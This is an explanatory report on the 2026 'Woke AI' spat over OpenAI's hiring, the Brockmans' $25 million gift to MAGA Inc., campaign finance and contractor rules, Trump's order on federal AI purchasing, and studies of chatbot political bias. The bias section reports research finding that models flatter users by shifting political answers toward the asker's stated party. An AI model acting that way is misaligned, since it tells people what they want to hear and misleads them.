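# OpenAI's "Woke AI" Dispute and Greg Brockman's $25 Million Donation to MAGA Inc.

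## The people, the groups and the campaign money rules

In January 2026 the conservative podcaster Katie Miller called OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, "Woke AI" because it had hired Ann O'Leary, a former aide to Gavin Newsom and Hillary Clinton, to lead its global policy work. Kate Rouch, OpenAI's marketing chief, replied on X that not every executive there was an anti-Trump liberal, and cited $25 million that co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife Anna had given to "MAGA." She meant MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting President Trump. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them.

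Miller used "woke AI" to describe OpenAI's staff, though the term often refers to chatbots whose answers lean left. The argument was over which side OpenAI's leaders were on. The Decoder's *OpenAI CMO responds to "Woke AI" accusations* mentions no dispute about what ChatGPT tells its users.

### The people at OpenAI

O'Leary joined OpenAI as vice president of global policy. She had been chief of staff to Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, and a leading policy adviser to Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. Chris Lehane, the company's global affairs chief, also comes from Democratic politics. He worked in Bill Clinton's White House before moving into corporate strategy. OpenAI's policy team therefore had Democratic ties before O'Leary arrived, and Miller had some basis for her complaint, at least about that part of the company.

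The job of such a team is to secure laws the company can accept, whichever party writes them. In 2025 a large part of that job was preemption, which means using federal action to replace or block state AI laws. Schouten reported for CNN in *Trump's super PAC builds $300 million cash stockpile, fueling unrivaled fundraising pace* that OpenAI executives were among the industry leaders arguing that a patchwork of state rules would slow innovation. That December Trump signed an executive order that seeks to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules. A policy chief with a Democratic background could therefore work toward a goal the Trump White House shared.

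Rouch ran marketing, had no policy role, and was concerned with the company's public image. In the exchange, she described herself as a longtime Republican. She stepped down in April 2026 to focus on her recovery from cancer, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026), which does not suggest that the quarrel with Miller played any part.

Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president and co-founder. In the same reshuffle, he also took charge of products while a colleague was on sick leave, as The Decoder's *OpenAI reshuffles leadership as health issues force key executives to step back* reported. NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging* found that his largest federal contribution before September 2025 was $2,700, given in 2016 to Hillary Clinton's campaign, which O'Leary was advising. His wife, Anna, was also a donor in her own right. The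 couple put a separate $25 million into Leading the Future, a super PAC network funded by AI investors and executives. As president of an AI company, Brockman stands to gain from light regulation, whatever his reasons for giving.

### Katie Miller and Elon Musk

Miller served in both Trump administrations and is married to Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff. At the start of Trump's second term she worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting effort that Elon Musk led, and she left the government with him at the end of May 2025.

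She then went to work for Musk directly, including for xAI, his AI company and a competitor of OpenAI. On July 2, 2025, she emailed reporters from an xAI address to tell them the company had received a permit for gas turbines at its Memphis data center. Mathews (2025), in *Katie Miller—who left Trump's White House with Elon Musk—surfaces at xAI*, found at least one earlier email to reporters, sent in late June, about air pollution near the site. Miller did not immediately answer questions about her role at xAI.

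By August 7, Katie Miller had given up full-time work for Musk and was launching her podcast, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). The show had a few outside investors, whom Axios did not name. She said she did not plan to focus on politics and hoped to have Musk as a guest. Musk and cabinet secretaries later appeared on the show, according to E&E News' *What Katie Miller's podcast reveals about Trump's team*.

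Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. He started xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in 2023. At the time of the exchange, he was suing OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Brockman, alleging that they had betrayed the organization's nonprofit mission. OpenAI and xAI were also seeking the same government customers. Fortune (2025) reported in July that xAI had signed a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had won awards of the same size.

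All this gives readers a reason to doubt that Miller is a neutral critic of OpenAI, but it does not show that Musk had any hand in her post. She has her own political commitments, and a conservative podcaster could object to a Clinton adviser without a rival company's prompting. Musk himself gave $5 million to MAGA Inc. on June 27, 2025, weeks after his public falling-out with Trump, as NOTUS reported from the committee's filing. If supporting the committee shows loyalty to Trump, then both Musk, Miller's former employer, and Brockman, OpenAI's president, had shown it within about three months of each other.

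### What a super PAC may do

American law keeps direct gifts to candidates small. In the 2025–2026 election cycle, one person may give $3,500 per election to a candidate's campaign, $5,000 a year to a political committee that gives to candidates, and $44,300 a year to a national party committee. These figures come from *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025), published by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency to which political committees report their donors and spending. Super PACs such as MAGA Inc. may accept unlimited amounts from individuals, corporations and labor unions. The Brockmans' gift to MAGA Inc. was about seven thousand times the limit for a candidate.

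The reason is a March 2010 court decision, *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. SpeechNow was a nonprofit group that wanted to run election advertisements with money from individuals. Under the rules of the time, it would have counted as an ordinary political committee, and no donor could have given it more than $5,000 a year. The federal appeals court in Washington struck down that limit as it applied to the group. According to the FEC's summary (2010), the court reasoned that a cap on contributions burdens free speech, so the government needs a strong enough interest to justify it, and the interest at issue was preventing corruption. Two months earlier, the Supreme Court had held in *Citizens United v. FEC* that the government has no anti-corruption interest in limiting independent spending. The appeals court concluded that contributions to a group that does only independent spending cannot corrupt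 either.

The argument depends entirely on the meaning of "independent." An independent expenditure pays for a message that openly urges people to elect or defeat a named candidate, and the spender may not cooperate with the candidate or a party on it or make it at their request. A super PAC also may not give money to a campaign, according to the FEC's *Limits on contributions made by nonconnected PACs*.

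Critics think this reasoning doesn't fit MAGA Inc. well. According to Public Citizen's *MEMO*, Trump hosted and attended dinners for the committee in 2025 at $1 million a plate, and a "Crypto & AI Innovators Dinner" at $1.5 million a plate. The Brennan Center's *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026) adds that 96 percent of the money came from donations of $1 million or more, that the committee had no public plan for spending it, and that Trump cannot run again. In the critics' view, donors were buying goodwill from a sitting president more than advertisements for any candidate. Some donors reject this. The venture capitalist Asha Jadeja, who gave $5 million in the fall of 2025, told NOTUS that her gift brought no special privileges "except sincere thank you."

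The critics are right that the rules have a gap. The rules on independence govern how a super PAC spends its money, especially whether it plans its advertising with a candidate. A donor who gives hoping to please an officeholder breaks none of these rules, as long as there is no bargain. The legality of a gift to MAGA Inc. therefore doesn't show what the donor hoped to get from it.

### Why a September gift came to light in January

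The *SpeechNow* court removed the limits but kept the duty to disclose, reasoning that the public has an interest in knowing who pays for election messages. In years without a regular federal election, committees that normally report every quarter report only twice a year, according to the FEC's *2025 Semi-annual reports (PACs and parties)*. MAGA Inc. followed this schedule. Its midyear report, *FEC Form 3X* (2025), covered January 1 to June 30, so it could not include a gift made in September. The next regular report was not due until January 31, 2026.

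A special election in Tennessee seems to have brought the date forward. Voters in the state's 7th congressional district voted on December 2 to fill an empty House seat, and MAGA Inc. spent more than $1 million on the Republican, Matt Van Epps. Fortune (2025) reported in November that this was the committee's first campaign since the 2024 presidential race. Such spending can require a committee to file extra reports, on dates listed in the FEC's *Filing Dates for the Tennessee Special Election in the 7th Congressional District* (2025).

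| Report | Covers money received up to | Due | Could it show a September gift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midyear | June 30, 2025 | July 31, 2025 | No |
| Tennessee pre-election | November 12, 2025 | November 20, 2025 | Yes, if the committee had to file it |
| Tennessee post-election | December 22, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | Yes |
| Year-end | December 31, 2025 | January 31, 2026 | Yes |

The filing that revealed the Brockmans' donation covered July 1 to December 22, Schouten reported. MAGA Inc. submitted it on a Thursday, according to Fox News, and January 1, 2026 was a Thursday. These dates exactly match the Tennessee post-election report, though the link is inferred from the dates. Because a reporting period starts the day after the last one closed, the July 1 start implies that the committee filed no pre-election report, which would make sense if its Tennessee spending began after November 12.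 If that spending had begun a little earlier, a pre-election report would have made the gift public before Thanksgiving.

So the delay of more than three months was a normal result of the rules, and there is no evidence that anyone arranged it. Because of the delay, the donation was recent news when Miller and Rouch argued about it.

### Who may give, and what "personal capacity" means

Corporations can give to super PACs in their own names unless they sell to the federal government. Foris Dax, the parent company of Crypto.com, gave MAGA Inc. $30 million that way, according to the Brennan Center. The regulation in eCFR's *Federal Contractors* forbids federal contractors to contribute "directly or indirectly" to any party, committee or candidate in federal elections, and forbids anyone to knowingly ask them for such a contribution. The ban starts when the government asks for proposals or negotiations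 begin, whichever is earlier, and lasts until the work is complete or the talks have ended, whichever is later. The FEC's *Federal government contractors (2024)* confirms that the ban covers contributions to super PACs.

OpenAI was doing business with the federal government when the Brockmans gave in September 2025. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) announced a $200 million award to OpenAI Public Sector LLC to develop prototype AI tools for "warfighting and enterprise domains." The department committed just under $2 million at the outset and expected the work to finish in July 2026.

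Two details complicate this case. First, the award was an "other transaction agreement," which agencies use for research and prototypes outside the usual procurement rules. The contractor regulation does not mention such agreements, but it defines a contract broadly, as including any contract to supply services or materials for money that Congress has appropriated. A cautious company lawyer would surely assume that it applied. Second, the award went to an OpenAI unit with its own legal name. The FEC has sometimes treated a parent body as separate from a contractor it owns, in cases involving businesses owned by Native American tribes, and OpenAI's parent company might have tried a similar argument.

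A second arrangement dates from August 2025, when the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, announced that any federal agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 for a year. The GSA (2025) called this a partnership with OpenAI and said agencies could buy through its Multiple Award Schedule, a standing catalog of approved products. A GSA spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the product had already been "on contract" through the schedule at $191 per user a year (*GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*). Neither statement names the contract holder. Software companies often sell to the government through resellers, and the ban applies only to those who contract with it directly.

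A $25 million check from OpenAI to MAGA Inc. would thus have carried a serious risk of breaking federal law. Greg Brockman was free to donate because the same regulation does not stop a contractor's stockholders, officers or employees from giving out of "their personal assets." Individual contractors who challenged the ban in court argued that this exception was unfair to them. According to the FEC's summary of the case, the court answered that a corporate contractor's officials are legally distinct from the corporation. Anna Brockman, who was not a contractor and was giving her own money, was also free to donate.

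OpenAI says its executives make political donations in a "personal capacity," meaning with their own money and not on the company's behalf. Of these, only the source of the money matters for the contractor ban. If OpenAI had supplied or repaid the $25 million, the gift would have counted as an indirect contribution by the company, and the exception would not have protected it. An officer's motives are legally irrelevant, even if he wants exactly the policies his employer wants and says so in public. Rouch's use of the gift to defend the company did not legally make it OpenAI's.

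## How "woke AI" became an accusation and a federal rule, 2023 to 2025

Katie Miller's complaint was about a hire, but the phrase "woke AI" originally referred to what chatbots write. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in 2023 Hartmann and colleagues gave it the Political Compass Test, which scores economic and social views on separate axes. Its answers placed it in the left-libertarian quadrant, according to Törnberg and Schimmel's *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026). Sam Altman said that year that OpenAI would try to make the default version "as neutral as possible." According to Schaul's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026), Altman thought the solution was to let users personalize the chatbot, because people disagree about what neutral means.

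Musk used the complaint to market Grok as the "anti-woke" alternative to ChatGPT. In 2024 Altman asked Grok who would make the better president overall, and Grok picked Kamala Harris. Altman then asked which chatbot was "supposed to be the left-wing propaganda machine," as Tangermann reported for Futurism. One answer to one prompt is weak evidence about either product, but both men were arguing about the chatbots' answers rather than how the companies' employees voted.

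### The July 2025 order

Trump made the complaint federal policy on July 23, 2025, by signing Executive Order 14319. At an AI summit in Washington that day, he said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" (Michigan Public, *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies*, 2025).

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), the order published in the Federal Register, uses the word "woke" only in its title. The text targets "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). In AI, the order defines DEI to include suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how often each race or sex appears in a model's output, and discriminating by race or sex. The order also counts the "incorporation" of concepts such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. "Incorporation" is much harder to test for than a false statement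 about race, because a model has to use the concept of systemic racism even to explain why conservatives reject it.

The order gives three examples and names no company. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third generated a response that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Two examples involve images, but the binding rules cover large language models (LLMs), which produce text.

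Under those rules, agencies may buy only LLMs whose developers followed two "Unbiased AI Principles." The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan and not slant answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI." Developers may not intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's output unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

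The ban in that last sentence arguably doesn't apply if a model picked up a left lean from its training text without anyone at the company intending it, although an agency could still object that the tool isn't neutral. A developer that did intend a slant can disclose it, and the order tells the budget office to accept disclosure of a model's specifications, its test results or its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives the model before a user types anything. The order does not cover the chatbots the public uses, on the ground that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private marketplace.

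### What vendors must show, and what happens if a model fails

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) turned the order into instructions for agencies. Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued the memo on December 11, three weeks after the order's deadline. He restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI," and the memo never mentions DEI.

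Every vendor of an LLM must supply four things:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes training, known risks and test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

None of these has to include a test for political bias. An agency that wants more assurance may ask the vendor to disclose system prompts, content filters, any training done abroad, changes made to satisfy foreign regulators, and the results of its own bias tests. Vought's example of such a test uses pairs of prompts on political topics. Neither the order nor the memo requires a particular test or sets a passing score.

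If a model fails, the vendor gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the vendor refuses, the agency may end the contract for default and charge it the cost of removing the system. To make that possible, Vought told agencies to write the disclosure requirements into contracts as conditions of eligibility and payment. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures, and the memo expires two years after its date unless the budget director extends it.

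National security systems fall outside the rule, which could exempt some of OpenAI's work for the Defense Department, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply the rule there where practicable. Agencies need to revise existing contracts only "to the extent practicable," and at the latest before they use an option to extend one. Agencies that had already signed up for the $1 ChatGPT offer from August 2025 came under this softer rule, while new orders after December 11 had to include the new terms. Hickok (2026) criticized the memo in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism seems right, because an agency that follows the memo exactly may never see a bias measurement by anyone except the vendor.

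### OpenAI's test of its own models

OpenAI published such a measurement in October 2025, between the order and Vought's memo. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and an emotionally charged version from each side. A grader, itself an OpenAI model (GPT-5 thinking), scored every answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means very biased. It looked for five faults:

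- **User invalidation:** dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- **User escalation:** repeating and amplifying the user's political stance.
- **Personal political expression:** presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
- **Asymmetric coverage:** stressing one side where several are legitimate and the user did not ask for just one.
- **Political refusal:** declining a political question without a valid reason.

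The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little or no bias. Charged questions produced moderate bias, and liberal ones had a stronger effect than conservative ones. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that under 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias.

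That last percentage covers all ChatGPT conversations, most of which aren't about politics, so it doesn't show how often political answers are slanted. The score from 0 to 1 doesn't show the direction of a slant, so a model could earn 0.1 by leaning left, leaning right or flattering everyone. OpenAI also wrote the questions, grading instructions and reference answers, and it left out responses that rely on web search. The test can track whether OpenAI's models improve by OpenAI's standard, but it can't settle a dispute with people who doubt that standard.

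### What outsiders found

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, has doubts about testing chatbots with political quizzes because the quizzes don't resemble the way people use chatbots. He, Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, raters saw nearly all the models' responses as left-leaning. Both Democrats and Republicans saw the lean, though Republicans found it stronger. According to Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025), OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived left slant, four times that of Google's. Musk's xAI came second. Hall wrote in *AI's Political Architecture* that in a later round, which covered the major models released by late summer 2025, Americans judged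 xAI's Grok the most left-wing.

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared votes generated by models with real parliamentary votes. The models again came out left-leaning or centrist, with a bias against right-conservative parties.

In June 2026 the Washington Post reused the Stanford and Dartmouth questions to test newer models. Schaul limited each answer to 30 words and sorted them by hand into those with left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the result for each model.

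| Model | Company | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 70% |
| Arya | Gab | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 7% |

GPT-5.5 backed higher taxes on the wealthy, single-payer health care and abolishing the electoral college, and it gave an exclusively right-leaning answer only once. OpenAI told the Post that it could not replicate the findings. Anthropic objected that Claude usually has more room for context than the 30-word limit allowed, which is a fair point. But Gemini presented both sides 93 percent of the time under the same limit, so the limit alone can't explain OpenAI's result.

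The best evidence on the other side is a Swedish study described in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). Six models wrote just over 148,000 texts on 107 political issues, and the researchers compared these with the positions of Swedish parties. They found no clear preference for any party, though Grok was the outlier on migration, crime and gender. GPT stood out for mostly neutral, balanced texts.

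The two results may differ partly because the Swedish team had the models write analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts. The standard for what counts as left-wing also differs. Sweden already pays for health care mainly through taxes, so support for public funding would be unremarkable there, even where it counts as left-wing in the United States.

### How much depends on the prompt

Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether models' political answers depend on who is asking. They gave six models, including GPT-5, three sets of political questions, among them 1,540 items from Pew Research Center surveys. They compared each model's answer to each survey item with the answers of Democratic and Republican respondents. When the models had no information about the asker, all six leaned left. On the 500 items that divide the parties most, their answers were closer to those of Democrats 70 to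 77 percent of the time.

When the researchers added one sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to between 14 and 43 percent. A matching sentence from a progressive Democrat raised the share only to between 85 and 93 percent. Törnberg and Schimmel attribute much of this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to give people the answers they seem to want. When asked what the unidentified asker wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time. They usually identified the asker as a researcher, a pollster or an academic, so on this account, a standard bias test partly measures how models tailor their answers to such people.

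*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight AI models on the Political Compass Test, varying the language, instructions, answer format and other features in 300 combinations. These changes moved the results considerably, though most of the models still leaned libertarian-left on average. The models were versions of Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, so the results do not describe ChatGPT.

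This objection weakens any claim that a model has one fixed ideology, but Törnberg and Schimmel still call the left lean under default prompts real. It is also unclear how large the shift is in everyday use, because few people state their party before asking about tariffs. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) offers the newest evidence. The Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states just before the November 2026 midterms. Every question was asked four times through each user's own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies rated the answers from −3 (favors Democrats) to +3 (favors Republicans), without being told the memory setting.

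Memory moved answers toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect. Of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, 2 contained an outright voting recommendation. The findings are preliminary, and the comparison can't show whether ChatGPT leans left overall because it isolates the effect of memory. The findings do suggest that ordinary personalization has a far weaker effect than the one-sentence declaration in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment.

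Other critics question what "neutral" means. The Decoder points out that the right-leaning position on some topics conflicts with scientific consensus, so requiring balance could mean requiring inaccurate answers. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan told the Post that neutrality is only one of several values that matter. Many scholars add that the middle is also a position, and that it tends to favor the stronger side.

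Hall replies that facts alone cannot settle most political questions, since people also have to apply their values. That answers the objection for much of the Post's list, including whether to abolish the death penalty or the electoral college. Those are not scientific questions, and a one-sided answer to them reflects a choice. Hall concedes the objection for the rest, calling neutrality "not a panacea" where facts or principles should outweigh how slanted an answer seems.

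### One question asked from two sides

OpenAI's published examples include a pair of charged questions about the Mexican border. The liberal version asks why the country funds "racist border militarization" while children die seeking asylum. The conservative version describes an invasion and asks why the military isn't making the border safer.

The methods would treat two hypothetical models differently. Model A agrees with the liberal questioner and omits the case for enforcement, but gives the conservative questioner arguments on both sides. Model B agrees with whoever is asking. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, uses one of these methods, which it calls "Paired Prompts," to check whether a model responds differently to requests on the same topic from opposing sides.

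| Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's grader | High bias score for the first answer, low for the second | High bias scores for both |
| Anthropic's paired prompts, judged on equal treatment alone | Unequal treatment | Equal treatment |
| Schaul's sorting | One left-only answer, one with both sides: leans left | One left-only, one right-only: no overall lean |
| Ratings by the public | Left of center on average | Near the center on average |
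| Törnberg and Schimmel's stated identities, with the question recast as multiple choice | Moves from left to center | Moves from left to right |

Model B never gives a balanced answer, yet it looks fair by three of the five methods. It might also satisfy the neutrality principle in Trump's order, which permits partisan judgments that the user prompted. An agency would have a better case against it under the order's truth-seeking principle if agreeing with users led it to state falsehoods. A serious test therefore has to examine each answer separately as well as compare the two.

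### A model's answers and a company's staff

All of these methods examine models' answers, while Miller's accusation that OpenAI's leaders are liberals rests on other evidence, such as résumés and political donations. Proving that the leaders are liberals would not establish whether the models' answers are biased, or vice versa.

A model's political lean can come from its training text, the workers who score its responses during training, or the company's instructions to it. Executives control some of this, but there is no sign that a head of global policy such as O'Leary does. An owner's politics also don't reliably carry over to the model. Gab, a right-wing social media site, advertises its model Arya as "built with Christian values and conservative principles," but in the Post's test Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Musk's Grok also leaned left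 in that test.

Leaders can still steer a model. On trans rights, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position that matched Musk's, which The Decoder reads as deliberate intervention. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed significantly as politics in Washington shifted. Liberal executives might have a motive to slant a model too, which matters because the order bans intentional slanting. But a motive doesn't prove that anyone acted on it. To connect the two accusations, a critic would need evidence of an instruction or a training decision, and O'Leary's career is evidence of neither.

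Rouch's defense has the same limit. Greg Brockman's donation to MAGA Inc. is evidence about the politics of one of OpenAI's leaders, so it cannot show that ChatGPT is balanced. Brockman donated in September 2025, and nine months later GPT-5.5 gave the most left-leaning answers of the six models the Post tested.

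## The Brockmans' donations, August to December 2025

Greg and Anna Brockman gave $50 million to two political committees on September 12, 2025. Their $25 million gift to MAGA Inc. was the one Rouch later cited. The other $25 million went to Leading the Future, the super PAC network that AI investors and executives had launched a few weeks earlier. Reporters have since credited the couple with $25 million, $50 million or $75 million, depending on whether they counted one committee or both, and whether they counted money paid or money promised.

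### The failed ban on state AI laws

The AI industry had recently lost a fight in Congress over a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. House Republicans had put the moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill, a budget bill that Trump backed, earlier in 2025. According to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz both supported preempting state laws in this way. The moratorium would have blocked state laws such as those that prohibit using AI to discriminate, protect minors from manipulation, or require transparency for consumers (Massoglia, 2025, *Money in Politics Roundup*).

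An AI company has reason to want such a ban because, without one, a firm that offers the same chatbot everywhere has to follow the strictest state's rules in every state or build different versions. But members of both parties objected, and the Senate removed the moratorium from the bill. Thom Tillis of North Carolina was the only senator who did not vote to remove it.

The White House was already friendly to the industry. Trump had rescinded Biden's AI rules on his first day back in office, and in July 2025 he issued an AI Action Plan with more than 90 federal actions, most of them meant to help American AI companies through deregulation, new infrastructure and competition with other countries. Massoglia found that much of the plan echoed the industry's lobbyists. In August the industry still lacked protection from state regulation. The Senate vote suggested that few members would openly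 defend a ban, but supporters of the moratorium were signaling that they would try again.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been donating to some of the lawmakers involved. A month before the 2024 election, he gave $3,300 each to Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, who both became central to the fight over the moratorium. In 2025 he gave the legal maximum to Tillis and to Brett Guthrie, the House committee chairman who backed the moratorium and promised to keep working on preemption. Legal limits kept these donations small, so anyone in the industry who wanted to spend more on elections needed a super PAC.

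### The launch of Leading the Future

Leading the Future announced its launch in late August 2025, with plans to raise $100 million before the 2026 midterms. It planned to support AI-friendly candidates from both parties in federal and state races, and to oppose those it thought were holding the industry back. It would start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. Its leaders complained about people who wanted to "erect a patchwork of regulation." The Wall Street Journal reported that the group's positions would mostly match those of David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

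The two people running Leading the Future came from opposite parties. Josh Vlasto had worked for the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer, and Zac Moffatt had been digital director of Mitt Romney's campaign. Vlasto was also a spokesman and strategist for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which Leading the Future hoped to imitate.

Fairshake and two allied groups spent $290 million on the 2024 elections, according to NBC News' *AI, crypto and Trump super PACs stash millions*. They helped a Republican defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a cryptocurrency skeptic, and opposed Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California. They also supported Democrats in Arizona and Michigan. NOTUS called Fairshake's money "a guillotine hanging over the heads of lawmakers." A network like this can influence lawmakers it never spends against, because they have seen what happened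 to a colleague.

Massoglia reported in October that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, had pledged $50 million of the $100 million, and the Brockmans had pledged the other $50 million. The network named other supporters, including the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale and the AI company Perplexity, but they gave far less, with Perplexity giving $100,000.

The first payments came before the public announcement. Leading the Future's FEC filing, *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), dates both Perplexity's gift and Andreessen Horowitz's $25 million to August 22. The committee attributed half of the firm's money to each founder.

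### September 12

On September 4, the Brockmans attended a White House dinner that Trump and the First Lady hosted for technology executives. Altman thanked Trump for being "such a pro-business, pro-innovation President." Greg Brockman said he was "very impressed with how this Administration has really embraced AI," and praised its optimism, according to The White House's *President Trump, Tech Leaders Unite to Power American AI Dominance* (2025).

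The guest list that Sherwood News published also includes Meredith O'Rourke, who ran fundraising for Trump's 2024 campaign. She was leading private fundraising for the new White House ballroom, and she reportedly tells Trump who has given, according to the Brennan Center. The list can't show whether O'Rourke and the Brockmans discussed a donation that evening, and the couple may have decided on the gift long before.

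Eight days after the dinner, the Brockmans made four contributions of $12.5 million.

| Donor | To MAGA Inc. | To Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |
| Anna Brockman | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |
| Total | $25 million | $25 million |

Leading the Future's report has an entry for each spouse, dated September 12. Greg Brockman's entry lists his employer as OpenAI and his job as president and co-founder. The federal form has a field for every individual donor's employer, so OpenAI's name there does not mean the company was involved in the gift. The committee had no employer or occupation for Anna Brockman and noted that it had asked for them.

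*OpenAI exec becomes top Trump donor with $25 million gift* gives the same date for the MAGA Inc. donation, based on the committee's own filing. The filing shows $12.5 million from each spouse, according to the New York Times as quoted by AlterNet, and NBC News' *New megadonors with major business before the government back Trump's super PAC* reported that both gifts came on the same day. Several outlets, including Bloomberg Government in *Schwarzman, OpenAI's Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026), credited the whole $25 million to Greg Brockman, although half of it was legally his wife's contribution.

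The reports also disagree about how much the Brockmans gave Leading the Future. A profile of the couple in The Information, published in January 2026, said they had given it $50 million, but that was the amount they had pledged. The committee's report, not filed until January 30, showed that they had paid $25 million. According to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), they had paid no more by the end of March, while Andreessen and Horowitz had paid their $50 million in full. The Brockmans therefore gave the two committees a total of $50 million in 2025. The $75 million figure includes $25 million they had pledged but not yet paid.

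### How much of each committee's money it was

The couple's share of MAGA Inc.'s fundraising depends on the period. The filing that revealed the gift went through December 22, by which time the committee had raised about $102 million since July 1. It raised more than $289 million in all of 2025, according to NOTUS. MAGA Inc. had reported raising $176.9 million in the first half of the year, which leaves about $112 million for the second.

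| Committee and period | Money raised | The Brockmans' share |
|---|---|---|
| MAGA Inc., July 1 to December 22, 2025 | $102 million | 24.5% |
| MAGA Inc., July 1 to December 31, 2025 | About $112 million | About 22% |
| MAGA Inc., all of 2025 | $289 million | 8.7% |
| Leading the Future, August 15 to December 31, 2025 (contributions only) | $50.1 million | 49.9% |

The same sum therefore mattered far more to Leading the Future, which would have had half as much money without it. MAGA Inc. already had $196 million in the bank at the end of June, before the Brockmans gave anything. By the end of December, Leading the Future had passed on $5 million to each of two affiliated super PACs, Think Big and American Mission, NOTUS reported.

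Between July 1 and December 22, the couple together gave MAGA Inc. more than any other donor. Foris Dax, the operator of Crypto.com, was second with $20 million, and the private equity investor Konstantin Sokolov was third with $11 million. These three sources gave $56 million, or 55 percent of the total. Singh (2026), in *Trump-aligned MAGA Inc. super PAC enters 2026 with $300 million stockpile*, put their share at "nearly half," which is a little low.

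The ranking changes if the Brockmans count as separate donors, since Foris Dax gave more than either of them. It also changes over the full year, because Foris Dax had given earlier in 2025 too, for a total of $30 million. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and The Trump Admin*, a critical profile of Brockman, calls the couple MAGA Inc.'s largest donors of 2025, which is true only if companies don't count.

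Other donors have given MAGA Inc. as much as the Brockmans, some earlier and some later. The pipeline company Energy Transfer and its chief executive, Kelcy Warren, gave a combined $25 million after the 2024 election, by the Brennan Center's count. The Badger Project's *Hendricks gave $25M to MAGA Inc., her largest recorded political donation ever* (2026) reported that the Wisconsin Republican donor Diane Hendricks gave the same amount in 2026. The Brockmans' gift was more surprising because they had almost no record of giving, whereas Hendricks was already a regular donor to Republican candidates.

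### The earlier gift to Clinton

Accounts of Greg Brockman's earlier giving differ. NOTUS found no single contribution larger than the $2,700 he gave to Clinton's 2016 campaign, while WIRED reported that his donations to that campaign totaled $5,400.

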